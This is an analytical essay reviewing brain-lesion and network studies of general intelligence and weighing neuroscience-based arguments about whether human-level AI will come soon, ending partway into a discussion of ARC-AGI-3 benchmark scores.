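In a 2012 study, Barbey and colleagues examined 182 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War. They computed g from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, and a second score from five tests of executive function, such as sorting cards and planning moves. Low scores on both were associated with damage to frontal and parietal areas of the left hemisphere and to the white matter between them. The two scores correlated at 0.87, so the study was unlikely to find very different locations for them. Bullets and shrapnel can also tear fibres far from the wound, and Cipolotti and colleagues criticise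 a later study of veterans by Barbey's group for not modelling this damage. The 2012 study mapped only the damage that the researchers could trace on CT scans, so the area important for these scores may be larger than the map suggests. Its results pointed to a more limited system than the whole-brain theory that Aron Barbey proposed five years later.

In *Multivariate lesion-behavior mapping of general cognitive ability and its psychometric constituents*, Bowren and colleagues (2020) placed the main effect further back, in white matter beneath the left temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The critical fibres included the arcuate fasciculus, the bundle that P-FIT emphasises. Bowren's team built their map from patients with old injuries, but Sozer and colleagues report that it also predicted g in recently injured patients from the location of their damage alone.

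The 2026 study by Sozer and colleagues is the largest of these, with 473 patients and 23 tests. It again linked low g to damage in the white matter of the left hemisphere and in the area where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. It used the same University of Iowa patient registry as Bowren's study, with 71 people added, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Gläscher and colleagues had also used that registry.

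P-FIT predicts that people will lose general ability after damage to its frontal areas, its parietal areas or the fibres between them. These studies mostly support that prediction, and the importance of white matter is the best support yet for the theory's claim about communication between regions. But the damage that lowered general ability was mainly in the left hemisphere, which suggests a simpler explanation. Damage there often impairs language, and a patient who struggles with words will do badly on many tests.

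Sozer and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt this explanation. They used about as many visual tests as verbal ones, and their map for language differed in part from their map for g. But their statistical model requires g and language to be uncorrelated. If a loss of language lowers scores in verbal memory, arithmetic and general knowledge at once, the model will count much of that loss as low g. They acknowledge that they did not design their study to explain why g appears on the left.

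Two of their patients show why it is still worth separating g from narrower abilities. Both scored low on visuospatial ability when the researchers measured it in the ordinary way. One had right-hemisphere damage and average g. The other had left-hemisphere damage and low g, and once the researchers accounted for the low g, this patient's visuospatial ability was intact.

### Duncan's regions and their neighbours

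Duncan's theory makes a more exact prediction than P-FIT. Loss of fluid intelligence should depend on how much of the multiple-demand system a lesion destroys, and damage elsewhere should matter little. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, 2010) reports that earlier comparisons of patients with frontal and posterior damage had given no clear result. That would be expected if each group mixed patients whose lesions hit critical regions with patients whose lesions missed them. Woolgar and colleagues instead measured the amount of damage to the system's regions in each of 80 patients. Damage to these regions, in both frontal and parietal cortex, predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage outside them did not.

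Tests of this kind need an estimate of how patients would have scored before their injury. The researchers predicted this from age and a test of reading, a skill that tends to survive brain damage. They based the prediction on 33 healthy people, whose predicted and actual scores correlated at about 0.7. On an IQ scale, such estimates are typically off by about 11 points, which makes any real effect of damage look weaker.

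Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested the language explanation directly in the same 80 patients. Regions for language and for general control lie side by side in the frontal lobes, and their positions vary slightly between people. The researchers therefore scanned healthy people to work out how often each voxel belonged to either system. A lesion of 10 cubic centimetres in tissue that belonged to the multiple-demand system in 30% of people would count as 3 cubic centimetres of damage to that system.

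Weighted damage to the multiple-demand system correlated with the change in fluid intelligence at −0.30, while weighted damage to the language system had almost no correlation with it (0.04). Verbal fluency, the ability to produce many words beginning with a given letter, got worse with damage to the language system (−0.28) but not with damage to the multiple-demand system. Lesion size can't easily explain this double dissociation, because a patient with a larger lesion should do worse on both.

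The study is a weaker test of the language system's role than it seems, however, because the researchers excluded patients with overt aphasia (serious loss of language). In the 44 patients with damage to the frontal lobes, where the two systems are hardest to tell apart, the correlations were −0.26 and −0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A correlation of −0.30 also leaves 91% of the variation in loss unexplained. Woolgar and colleagues say that other regions and white matter may contribute.

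### Reasoning and the right frontal lobe

Cipolotti and colleagues studied a larger sample and reached a different conclusion. They gave 12 of Raven's harder matrix problems to 227 patients with stroke or tumour damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Mole and colleagues then gave an overlapping group of patients two new tests, one of analogy and one of deduction, and compared the patients with 81 healthy people.

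In the analogy test, people saw three coloured numbers and chose which of two other sets followed the same abstract rule. In the deduction test, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. Sometimes the statements didn't give enough information to tell. If Ana is taller than both Ben and Carl, for example, Ben may or may not be taller than Carl, so the correct response is that the conclusion doesn't follow. The table gives average scores, with the matrix results from the 2022 study and the others from the 2025 one.

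| Group | Matrices (out of 12) | Analogies (%) | Deductions with no definite answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.7 | 79 | 76 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.7 | 73 | 66 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.5 | 63 | 48 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobe | 8.0 | 79 | 69 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobe | 8.1 | 76 | 72 |

Patients with right frontal damage did worst on all three tests. Guessing gives 50% on both of the new tests. On analogies, these patients' margin over chance was less than half the healthy group's. On deductions without a definite answer, they did no better than guessing, though there were only six such questions. Lesion mapping linked poor scores on all three tests to damage in the right frontal lobe. It also linked poor scores on verbal fluency and the Stroop task to damage in the left frontal lobe, so the method could detect effects on the left.

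Both teams take this as evidence against P-FIT and the multiple-demand account, which predict losses after parietal damage too, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. In the 2022 study, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes scored 0.6 of a problem lower than healthy people. Before adjustment for age and reading, a 95% range for that difference runs from almost nothing to about 1.2 problems, which would be more than the average loss after left frontal damage. Cipolotti and colleagues also excluded patients with clear language or perceptual problems. These often follow damage towards the back of the brain, so the study may have left out the patients with the largest losses from posterior damage.

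Their test of Duncan's theory has its own flaw. They found that the extent of damage to the multiple-demand system did not predict matrix scores, but they measured extent as the share of a lesion that fell inside the system, whereas Duncan's prediction concerns how much of the system is destroyed. A lesion of 2 cubic centimetres wholly inside the system gets 100%, while one of 60 cubic centimetres half inside it gets 50%, although it has destroyed 15 times as much of the system. They also compared patients with and without any damage to the system, but the groups were very uneven, with 153 people in one and 23 in the other.

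The two sides also disagree about parietal damage. In parietal patients, Woolgar's team found a correlation of about −0.65 between damage to the multiple-demand system and fluid intelligence, while Cipolotti and colleagues found −0.06. But the first figure comes from about ten people and the second from no more than 20, so the difference could be due to chance. When Cipolotti and colleagues analysed the parts of the system separately, one part, in the right frontal lobe, did predict matrix scores. This suggests that Duncan may be right about some of his regions but wrong to treat them all as equally necessary.

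The right frontal lobe's contribution is less clear. In 2022, damage there impaired performance most on matrix problems where people could follow how a pattern progressed across the grid, and Cipolotti and colleagues suggested that seeing such progressions was the critical ability. Results from the analogy test contradict this. Patients with right and left frontal damage did not differ significantly on questions about progressions (69% and 75%), but they did on questions where one item was the odd one out (57% and 71%). Mole and colleagues now propose that the right frontal lobe helps people keep several unfamiliar pieces of information active at once. This is close to Duncan's idea of assembling the parts of a task, though it places this process mainly on one side of the brain.

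Whether left or right frontal damage lowers scores may depend on the test. An earlier study by the same London group found that right frontal damage lowered scores on Raven's matrices, while left frontal damage lowered scores on another test of fluid intelligence, which was verbal. The use of words can't fully explain this difference, because the 2025 deduction test was also entirely verbal. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) found that frontal patients had lower fluid intelligence than healthy people, but that the side of the damage made no significant difference. The study had only a few dozen patients, so it could have missed an effect of side.

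Brain damage also offers evidence on whether control is a single process, as Duncan holds, or several, as process overlap theory holds. If it is single, a loss of fluid intelligence should account for frontal patients' problems with other control tasks. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises work by Roca and colleagues in which it did so for card sorting, verbal fluency and switching between letters and numbers, but not for tests that require people to manage several goals at once. Chan and colleagues found that frontal patients' problems with fluency and the Stroop task remained after accounting for fluid intelligence. This finding favours several processes, but not decisively. Both tasks depend on producing words, and Woolgar and colleagues traced losses of fluency to the language system, so the patients' problems may reflect trouble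 with language rather than with a separate kind of control.

### Local damage with distant effects

Defenders of a whole-brain theory can accept all of these maps and still deny that intelligence is located in a particular part of the brain, because a lesion that looks local on a scan may disturb the entire network. Suppose eight regions form two groups of four, with every region directly connected to the others in its group, and a ninth region is a hub connected to all eight. The global efficiency of this network is 0.78. If a lesion destroys one of the eight, the efficiency of the remaining network is almost unchanged, at 0.79. Destroying the hub instead disconnects the two groups, and efficiency falls to 0.43.

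Network Neuroscience Theory predicts that how much a lesion disrupts the network's organisation will explain a patient's cognitive loss better than the lesion's size or location. Damage to white matter should be especially harmful, because one cut can disconnect many pairs of healthy regions. The findings of Gläscher, Barbey, Bowren and Sozer all fit the theory, but they also fit P-FIT, which likewise holds that intelligence depends on fibres between distant areas.

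Sozer and colleagues estimated which connections each lesion had cut. They laid the lesions over a map of white-matter pathways from healthy people and calculated what proportion of the streamlines between each pair of 245 regions passed through the damage. Low g was associated with lost connections across much of the left hemisphere, especially between frontal and temporal areas and between temporal and parietal areas, and with lost connections between the hemispheres.

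This map looks far more distributed than the lesion map, but it includes no new measurements of the patients. Many pathways cross in the white matter beneath the left temporo-parietal junction. If damage there lowers g for any reason, damage to every connection that passes through the area will correlate with lower g, even for connections that have nothing to do with intelligence. To tell which connections matter, researchers would have to compare patients whose lesions cut the same pathway at different points.

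Measuring metabolism across the injured brain partly avoids this problem. *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition* related patients' test scores to metabolic activity in each part of their brains, and found larger and more widespread critical areas than maps of visible damage had shown. Low metabolism can mark tissue that is intact but has lost its usual input, so these maps should include the distant effects of an injury, though they can't show where the dysfunction began.

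*Brain network topology and its cognitive impact in adult glioma survivors* (De Roeck, Blommaert and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing the prediction. The researchers mapped the white-matter networks of 50 people treated for glioma, a tumour that invades the surrounding brain tissue, and 50 healthy people. The putamen, a structure deep in the brain, was a hub less often in the survivors. Global efficiency correlated with scores on a matrix test at 0.57, about three times the effect that Buchanan and colleagues found in healthy people's white matter.

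A correlation that high should be interpreted cautiously. Some of the study's correlations come from about 92 people, so the researchers must have pooled patients and controls. If survivors as a group have both disrupted networks and lower scores, pooling produces a correlation even when efficiency is unrelated to scores within either group. Tumours and radiotherapy can also harm thinking in ways unrelated to efficiency. Testing the prediction requires a study that measures network organisation and the location of damage in the same patients, and checks whether organisation still predicts the loss of g once location is known.

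The hub argument also creates a problem for the theory. The brain's main hubs include parietal and temporal regions of the default mode network, so damage there should be among the most harmful. Yet in the two London studies, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes lost little reasoning ability. All of them had damage on one side only, and many hubs have a counterpart in the other hemisphere that could have taken over some of the work. But if an intact counterpart protects reasoning after parietal damage, it is unclear why an intact left frontal lobe does not do the same after right frontal damage.

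### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. *Development of above normal language and intelligence 21 years after left hemispherectomy* (Smith and Sugar, 1975) describes a man who lost his left hemisphere at age five and grew up to have above-average language and intelligence scores. His case shows that not every brain needs the left-sided areas in the Iowa maps, or both halves of the connectome, to develop normal intelligence.

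Such outcomes are unusual. In *The cognitive outcome of hemispherectomy in 71 children* (2004), Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues followed patients who had one hemisphere of the brain removed, and many had low scores both before and after the operation. Of the 53 patients whose IQ was measured both times, 34 changed by less than 15 points. Losing the hemisphere affected their scores so little because disease had usually disabled it already. In some children its functions had probably moved to the other hemisphere, and in others the abilities had never developed.

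This reorganisation is easier early in life, but it is not guaranteed. Adults who lose the left hemisphere to a tumour usually lose most of their speech, while young children can learn to speak with the right one. Yet in the 2004 study, children whose cortex had formed abnormally before birth scored lowest, even though their brains had had the longest time to adapt. Children with Rasmussen's syndrome, which inflames one hemisphere of a brain that had been developing normally, scored higher. The health of the remaining hemisphere therefore seems to matter at least as much as the age at which the other one fails.

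*Intrinsic functional connectivity of the brain in adults with a single cerebral hemisphere* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes brain scans of six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood and functioned well in daily life. The remaining hemisphere had the same set of networks as a hemisphere in a healthy brain, with normal connectivity within each network and stronger than normal connectivity between networks.

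Barbey could point to the stronger links between networks as a sign that integration across the brain sustains intelligence. The finding can't establish this, because the six people were chosen for functioning well, and nobody knows whether people who function badly after the same operation have weaker links. Duncan could just as fairly say that each of the six still has a frontoparietal control system in the remaining hemisphere.

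These cases show that reasoning does not depend on the right frontal lobe in every brain. It may still come to depend on that lobe as a normal brain matures, after which other regions can no longer take over if the lobe is damaged. Slow-growing tumours raise the same issue in adults, and Mole and colleagues acknowledge that some of their patients' brains may have reorganised before testing. If so, regions that looked unnecessary may once have been necessary, and the maps would understate how much of the brain a healthy adult uses to reason.

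## The argument from brain organisation to doubt about machine intelligence

Some researchers and writers take the organisation of the brain as a reason to doubt that human-level machine intelligence (AI that can do the range of intellectual work people can) will come soon or at all. The link between brain research and AI is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces AI back to their work and contrasts AI with the variety of cells and the intricate networks in real brains. Few people dispute these differences, but there is disagreement about whether they limit what machines can do.

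### Barbey's group on scaling

In its release on Barbey's 2026 study, the University of Notre Dame said that if human general intelligence comes from the organisation of the whole system rather than from a dedicated mechanism, general AI "may require more than the accumulation or scaling of specialized capabilities". Barbey added that many AI systems do specific tasks very well but struggle to apply what they know in different situations. He hopes that the brain's design will help engineers build better AI, though the release gives no timeline for this.

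The claim became stronger in the press, where Infobae reported the researchers as warning that enlarging isolated components would hardly achieve general AI, which would require a new architecture. Infobae gave no date for general AI either. Anyone who concludes from the study that general AI is far off also needs an assumption about how long it would take to develop what is missing.

The release's conclusion also doesn't depend on Barbey's theory. If Duncan is right that a control system assembles the parts of each task, a machine with many specialised skills and no such system would fall short of human-level intelligence too. Of the theories of g, only Thomson's suggests that accumulating enough separate processes would be enough. "Specialized capabilities" describes a chess program better than a language model, whose developers train one network on an enormous variety of text. The conclusion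 could be true of collections of narrow skills and still leave open what scaling a single broad network can achieve.

### The cost of communication

In *Beyond scaling* (2026), Paul Werbos and David Wack offer a physical reason why organisation might limit machines. They argue that as a system grows, the resources needed to carry information between its parts increase faster than those needed to process it. In 1974, Werbos developed backpropagation, a way of training neural networks by sending error signals backwards through them. Wack works on brain imaging.

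They cite a finding that, across 59 species of mammal, the volume of white matter rises with the volume of grey matter to the power 1.23. A tenfold increase in grey matter therefore comes with about 17 times as much white matter, so wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. In Werbos and Wack's account, primate brains evolved to limit this wiring, with a smaller fraction of neurons keeping long-range connections as brains grew. Human neurons have far fewer of certain ion channels, which carry electric current across the cell's membrane, than expected for their size. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy this saves may go into long-range connections.

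They see a similar problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer compares every piece of a text with every other, so 1,000 pieces require a million comparisons and 2,000 require four million. They call the resulting limit a "communication-energy wall". They propose their sequence of brain designs, from rodents through primates and humans to whales and dolphins, as a roadmap for AI. They place most current AI at the rodent level and give no dates for reaching the later levels.

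The parallel is loose because the resources a brain needs grow with its size, while the number of comparisons a transformer makes grows with the length of the text it handles at once. Developers can make a model larger without lengthening the text. Werbos and Wack also list techniques that already reduce the computation required, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each input. Their argument gives engineers a reason to redesign AI systems, but it doesn't show that the redesign will be slow.

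Their placement of current AI is also hard to accept. They define the rodent level by learning that comes only from an animal's own experience, not from watching others, whereas language models learn mostly from what people have written. The neuroscience they start from is contested too. They conclude from Lashley's experiments on rats that the amount of brain damage matters and its location doesn't, but location clearly matters in studies of human patients.

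### The slow pace of understanding

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves had earlier made an argument about timing. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they responded to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to outrun all human abilities by 2045, an event he calls the singularity. They argued that nobody can write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, so faster computers don't guarantee faster neuroscience. Allen and Greaves thought the singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming".

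AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to machine intelligence that the argument must rule out. Engineers could come to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain from scans, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would work by 2045. They argued that duplicating a brain from scans would still require understanding it, because a working model also requires knowledge of how each part behaves. They compared a scan to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which doesn't explain how the bird flies. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also relays this analogy.

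Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. That is true, but a copy made without understanding still has to include the right details, and nobody knows which details of a brain matter. An even harder obstacle, described in a later essay in The Transmitter, is that explaining behaviour fully might require recording a large fraction of the brain's neurons while stimulating another large fraction, which could be physically impossible.

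In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil argues that the brain's complexity is misleading, because billions of cells and trillions of connections do not "necessarily make its primary method complex". *A leading neuroscientist says Kurzweil's Singularity isn't going to happen* (2013), a repost of an MIT Technology Review report, quotes the passage. Language models show that a complex system can in principle have a simple method, since a comparatively short program sets their billions of adjustable numbers. They don't show that the brain works this way.

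Allen and Greaves's argument about the third route is weaker. The bird comparison even counts against them here, because people built aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird. Developers also built language models without first gaining a deep understanding of cognition, so at least some abilities that seemed to require such understanding do not. Allen and Greaves based their judgement of the third route on the progress of AI research up to 2011, so it now needs fresh evidence. AI Impacts makes the more general criticism that, without comparable measures of progress, nobody can derive a date from descriptions such as "slow" and "far".

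### Brains as uncomputable

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University who builds devices that connect brains to machines, said in 2013 that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it". He thinks the brain's most important features arise from unpredictable, non-linear interactions among billions of cells, and he compared it to the stock market, which nobody can predict.

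He expanded on this in a 2015 interview with Kathleen Miles. He argued that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain because evolution produced it through a series of random events, without a blueprint. He also pointed out that no computer can calculate some mathematical functions, and said that some natural phenomena, including the brain, are not computable either. Other neuroscientists are more hopeful. Miles mentions Winfried Denk, who thought that a method for digitally replicating a person's mind might exist in roughly 40 years.

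A process can be unpredictable and still be computable. For example, a computer can easily take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1 minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat. But any error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in a million ruins the forecast after about 20 steps. If brains behave like this, nobody will be able to predict a particular person's thoughts for long. A computer might still produce the same general kind of thinking, just as a weather model can produce realistic storms without correctly predicting next month's weather.

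To support the stronger claim, Nicolelis would have to show that intelligence depends on a function no computer can calculate. The imaging and lesion studies provide no evidence either way. The argument from evolution rules out too much. Hearts also evolved without a blueprint, yet engineers have built pumps that can take over their work.

Nicolelis also predicted that text composed by a computer would contain no metaphors, second meanings or irony. Language models now produce all three on request, though their quality is open to dispute. His doubts about machine consciousness and about copying an individual brain could still be right even though this prediction was wrong, but neither consciousness nor copying a brain is part of what human-level machine intelligence means.

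### Language and thought

A more recent argument against language models in particular relies on *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), which reviews evidence for a double dissociation between language and thought. Some people lose most of their language and can still reason, while others speak fluently and reason badly. Evelina Fedorenko told MIT News that the brain's language mechanisms are not really engaged when people think. She and her colleagues also argue that languages have features that protect meaning against noise and lapses of attention, which would be unnecessary if people used language mainly for private thought. Woolgar and colleagues' finding that damage to the multiple-demand system lowers fluid intelligence, while damage to the language system hardly does, also supports this distinction.

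Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, applied this research to AI in a November 2025 essay for The Verge. His central claim, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Can't Think*, is that because human thinking is largely independent of language, "we have little reason to believe" that increasingly sophisticated models of language will match or surpass human intelligence. He adds that people create knowledge when they become dissatisfied with the metaphors they have. The technology site Futurism went further, reporting that, according to an expert, language models are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent".

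*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, disputes this use of the neuroscience, and with good reason. A system trained on language can learn about more than language. For example, a network will better predict the word that follows "The remainder when 47 is divided by 5 is" if it has learned some arithmetic. Fedorenko and her colleagues conclude, according to Medical Xpress (2024), that language reflects the sophistication of human cognition, which is a reason to expect this kind of learning from text. Their evidence is about which brain systems people use when they think, so it can't show what an artificial network will learn from text.

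Riley and his supporters can answer that text records the results of thinking and leaves out much of the experience behind it. Babies learn about objects and people by experimenting, long before they can talk. This gap in text is a serious concern for physical skills and everyday cause and effect, but less serious for mathematics or programming, where people write down much of the work itself.

Researchers also dispute whether language is separate from thought. Watumull (2024) argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts and that we use it mainly to communicate with ourselves. He argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, so his case is weaker than one based on patients. Werbos and Wack describe Ildefonso, a deaf man who learned his first language in his late twenties. He could plan before then, but they report that he gained abstract relational reasoning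 only with language. A single case can't settle the question, but this one suggests that language may extend thought without being necessary for all of it. The location of language in the brain is also contested, and Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, has published a reply to the article *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*.

Riley's and Barbey's arguments also rely on different claims about the brain. Riley's requires language to be a system that thinking can largely do without, while Barbey's group found useful information about g in all twelve networks on their map. Both could be right, because a network's connections can predict g even if reasoning doesn't depend on that network. But in that case, predicting g from a network doesn't show that intelligence needs it.

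### The premises behind the argument

To get from any of this neuroscience to a conclusion about timing, one needs something like the following argument:

1. The generality of human intelligence comes from a certain organisation of the brain.
2. Present AI lacks that organisation.
3. Nothing else will produce general intelligence.
4. Engineers cannot supply that organisation soon.

The conclusion is that human-level machine intelligence won't come soon. None of these writers defends all four premises in this form. Barbey's claims come closest to the first two, Nicolelis denies that engineers will ever reproduce the brain, and Allen and Greaves concentrate on the fourth. The conclusion depends on all four premises, so someone who is 80% sure of each, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure that they all hold (0.8⁴).

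The neuroscience partly supports the first premise. Damage to some frontal and parietal areas and to the white matter between them lowers test scores, so organisation in a broad sense matters. The evidence for any particular whole-brain arrangement is much weaker, since most measures of the whole functional network at rest are almost unrelated to g.

The first premise also conflates g, which describes differences among people, with generality, the breadth of what one person can do. Nearly everyone in the imaging studies, including the low scorers, can hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new game. A brain feature that separates high scorers from low scorers may therefore have little to do with what makes all of them generally intelligent.

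Comparisons between species support this suspicion. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* examined 14 primate species whose brains varied 350-fold in size. Larger brains had sparser long-range connections, longer communication paths and more local clustering. Barbey's group, however, found shorter paths in people with higher g. If short paths made a brain generally intelligent, one would expect the large-brained primates to have them.

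Barbey can reply that differences among people are still a reasonable clue, since a feature that makes some people more able than others might well contribute to ability in general. That is a reason to test his theory in machines, but it doesn't show that machines need the feature.

Studies of people can't establish the second premise, because it is about machines. The premise requires brains and computers to differ in the relevant organisation, not just in their materials. A lack of short paths is unlikely to be that difference, because a transformer's paths are about as short as possible if one treats the pieces of text as nodes. Barbey could object that the proper nodes are the model's internal parts, or that what matters is how flexibly those parts regroup. Someone would then have to measure the paths between those parts, or their flexibility, and show that the result explains which models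 generalise well.

The third premise has the least support. A study that compares people with other people contains no examples of intelligence produced in another way, so it can't show that no other way exists. Sceptics can make the weaker claim that the human brain is the only system known to have reached human-level generality. This is a fair reason for caution about untried designs, but the conclusion then depends on how well those designs perform, which has to be determined by testing AI.

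The neuroscience does not support the fourth premise either. Brain scans provide no evidence about how fast engineering progresses, and the complexity brake slows progress only if engineers have to understand the brain first.

### Different structures for the same function

Multiple realisability is the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or ability. Philosophers often use pain as an example, since an octopus might feel it with a nervous system very unlike a human one. If intelligence is multiply realisable, an electronic machine could have it without nerve cells.

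This answers Nicolelis's claim that the human brain's aptitudes are unique to it, or at least contradicts what he assumes. It is a weaker answer to Barbey, because intelligence might require the same organisation even if silicon can replace nerve cells. Rejecting the third premise requires the further claim that different organisations can produce the same ability.

In computing, differently organised methods often produce the same result. One way to sort a list is to insert each item in turn into its place among those already sorted. Another is to merge short sorted lists into longer ones. The sorted lists are identical, but for 1,000 items the first method can need 499,500 comparisons, while the second always needs fewer than 9,000. A sceptic could use the same example to argue that a machine with the wrong organisation could be intelligent in principle but may need far too much computation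 or energy in practice. Werbos and Wack make this sort of case when they stress how much less energy nerve cells use than artificial hardware. This is the best version of the third premise, but it requires an estimate of how much computation or energy a differently organised general intelligence would need, and they don't provide one.

Birds are the nearest thing to a natural test of whether complex thinking requires a brain laid out like a mammal's. According to Werbos and Wack, crows can plan how many calls to make and pass on their knowledge of dangerous people, although birds have no neocortex (the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex) and don't separate grey from white matter as mammals do. So complex thinking doesn't require the mammalian layout. Sceptics can point out that birds, like mammals, have nerve cells and bodies, that the two groups share a long evolutionary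 history, and that crows' intelligence is much less general than ours. Whether bird brains share some deeper principle with ours remains open.

### Copying the organisation or finding it by training

Even if general intelligence needs a brain-like organisation, engineers might copy it. *Making BREAD* (2019) recommends that AI designers borrow from the brain, including its energy-saving small-world wiring. If Barbey is right, engineers can learn from his theory what to aim for, which could bring general AI closer.

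Sceptics can answer that knowing a principle is far from having a design. Rerouting a few edges in a ring can make a small-world network, but that network has no intelligence. The properties that researchers can measure in the connectome are therefore at best a small part of what a machine would need. This is a good reply to anyone who expects to copy the brain quickly, but it also weakens the sceptics' original argument. If small-worldness is easy to supply, its absence can't be what prevents machines from reaching human-level intelligence, and sceptics have to say what else is missing.

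Training might also find a suitable organisation without anyone designing it. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) attributes recent advances in AI largely to scaling up simple circuits and their training data. Transformers scaled up in this way developed in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the input. One proposed explanation, the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a larger network is more likely to contain, before any training, a small subnetwork that happens to suit complex processing. For example, if each possible subnetwork independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being suitable, the chance that at least one was suitable would be about 10% with 100,000 subnetworks and over 99.99% with ten million.

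The same work draws a parallel with the brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses and prunes the weak ones, and suggests that scale contributed to human abilities too. This is only an analogy, but it weighs against a sharp contrast between human organisation and artificial scaling. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* makes the bolder claim that networks trained on single tasks and networks trained as general predictors seem to end up with the same universal representation. If so, training might reach general knowledge from many starting points.

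Learning reorganises human brains as well. Werbos and Wack report that six months of literacy training changed the white matter of adults who had been unable to read, and that IQ scores rose by about 30 points in the twentieth century with no biological change in the species. Sceptics can reply that education works on a brain that evolution had already organised, and that training a network develops only the abilities its objective rewards. A network could have the same knowledge of the world as every other network and still be bad at deciding which part of that knowledge a new problem requires.

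### What each theory would ask of a machine

The theories of human intelligence suggest different things for that sceptic to look for. The table assumes that each theory is true of people and also holds for machines, though none of the brain studies can show that it holds for machines.

| Theory | What a machine would need | What its absence would look like |
|---|---|---|
| P-FIT | Good exchange between the parts that represent a problem and the parts that test rules | The parts work separately, but the machine can't test rules on what it has represented |
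| Multiple-demand account | A control process that divides a task and assembles what each part requires | The machine does each step alone and fails when it has to organise them |
| Process overlap theory | Adequate executive processes, with no single one needed for every task | A few weak processes cause failures on many unrelated tasks |
| Thomson's theory | Enough separate processes to cover the tasks | Failures depend on how many of the required processes are missing |
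| Network Neuroscience Theory | An overall organisation that can regroup its parts for new demands | Better parts bring little improvement on unfamiliar combinations |

Process overlap theory shows most clearly why adding specialised skill might not be enough. In Kovacs and Conway's equation, a machine whose executive processes fall 2 units short of a task's demands has at most a 12% chance of success, however much specialised ability engineers add. Raising that ability from 2 units above the task's demands to 4 increases the chance only from 10% to just under 12%. Notre Dame's warning about scaling specialised capabilities describes the same pattern, and the equation produces it without any special arrangement of the whole network.

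The theories also differ in how much engineers would have to rebuild. If Duncan's account held for machines, engineers might add a program that divides each problem into steps and gives a model only what it needs for the current one. If P-FIT held, they could concentrate on the links between particular components. Barbey's theory leaves less room for such targeted changes, because the missing property would belong to the system as a whole. It therefore gives the most reason to expect a fundamental redesign. However, the whole-network measures meant to support it are among the least reliable predictors of human intelligence.

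## Whether present AI systems lack generality and integration

Barbey claims that many AI systems do specific tasks well but transfer what they know poorly. Researchers can check this by testing the systems on unfamiliar tasks, but they have to examine how information moves inside the systems to see whether integration is lacking.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI tests, released a benchmark that addresses transfer directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games that come with no stated rules or aim. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. The games use no language and require only a few basic concepts, such as that of an object. Later levels recombine elements from earlier ones, so a trick that works once is rarely enough. Developers can practise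 on 25 public games, but the main scores come from 55 others that only the organisers run.

People can solve all of the games, whereas the best AI system scored 0.50% at the release. That figure is not the share of games it solved. According to *Schema* (2026), a system's score on a game depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs:

score = Σ l × min(1.15, (h / a)²) ÷ Σ l.

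Here l is the level number, h is the number of actions people typically needed for that level, and a is the number the system used. The first sum covers the levels the system completed, and the second covers all levels. The score also can't exceed what the system would get for completing the same levels with a = h.

In a game with five levels, each weighted by its number, the weights add up to 15. A system that completes only the first three levels at human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as people do, its score falls by three quarters, to 10%. A system that completed all five levels with ten times as many actions would score only 1%. A score near zero can therefore mean that a system failed or that it finished by trial and error.

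Scores rose quickly over the following six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions.

These systems had not seen the games before, but they may have been trained on similar ones. A developer can make many puzzles that resemble the public games and train a model on them. The model could then do well on the hidden games without adapting any better to other kinds of task. Anthropic did not explain the gain in Claude Opus 5. The Decoder, a technology news site, considers targeted training a plausible factor and reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains. The rise is good evidence of transfer from some games to others, but weaker evidence of transfer to other kinds of task.

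### Keeping the reasoning between moves

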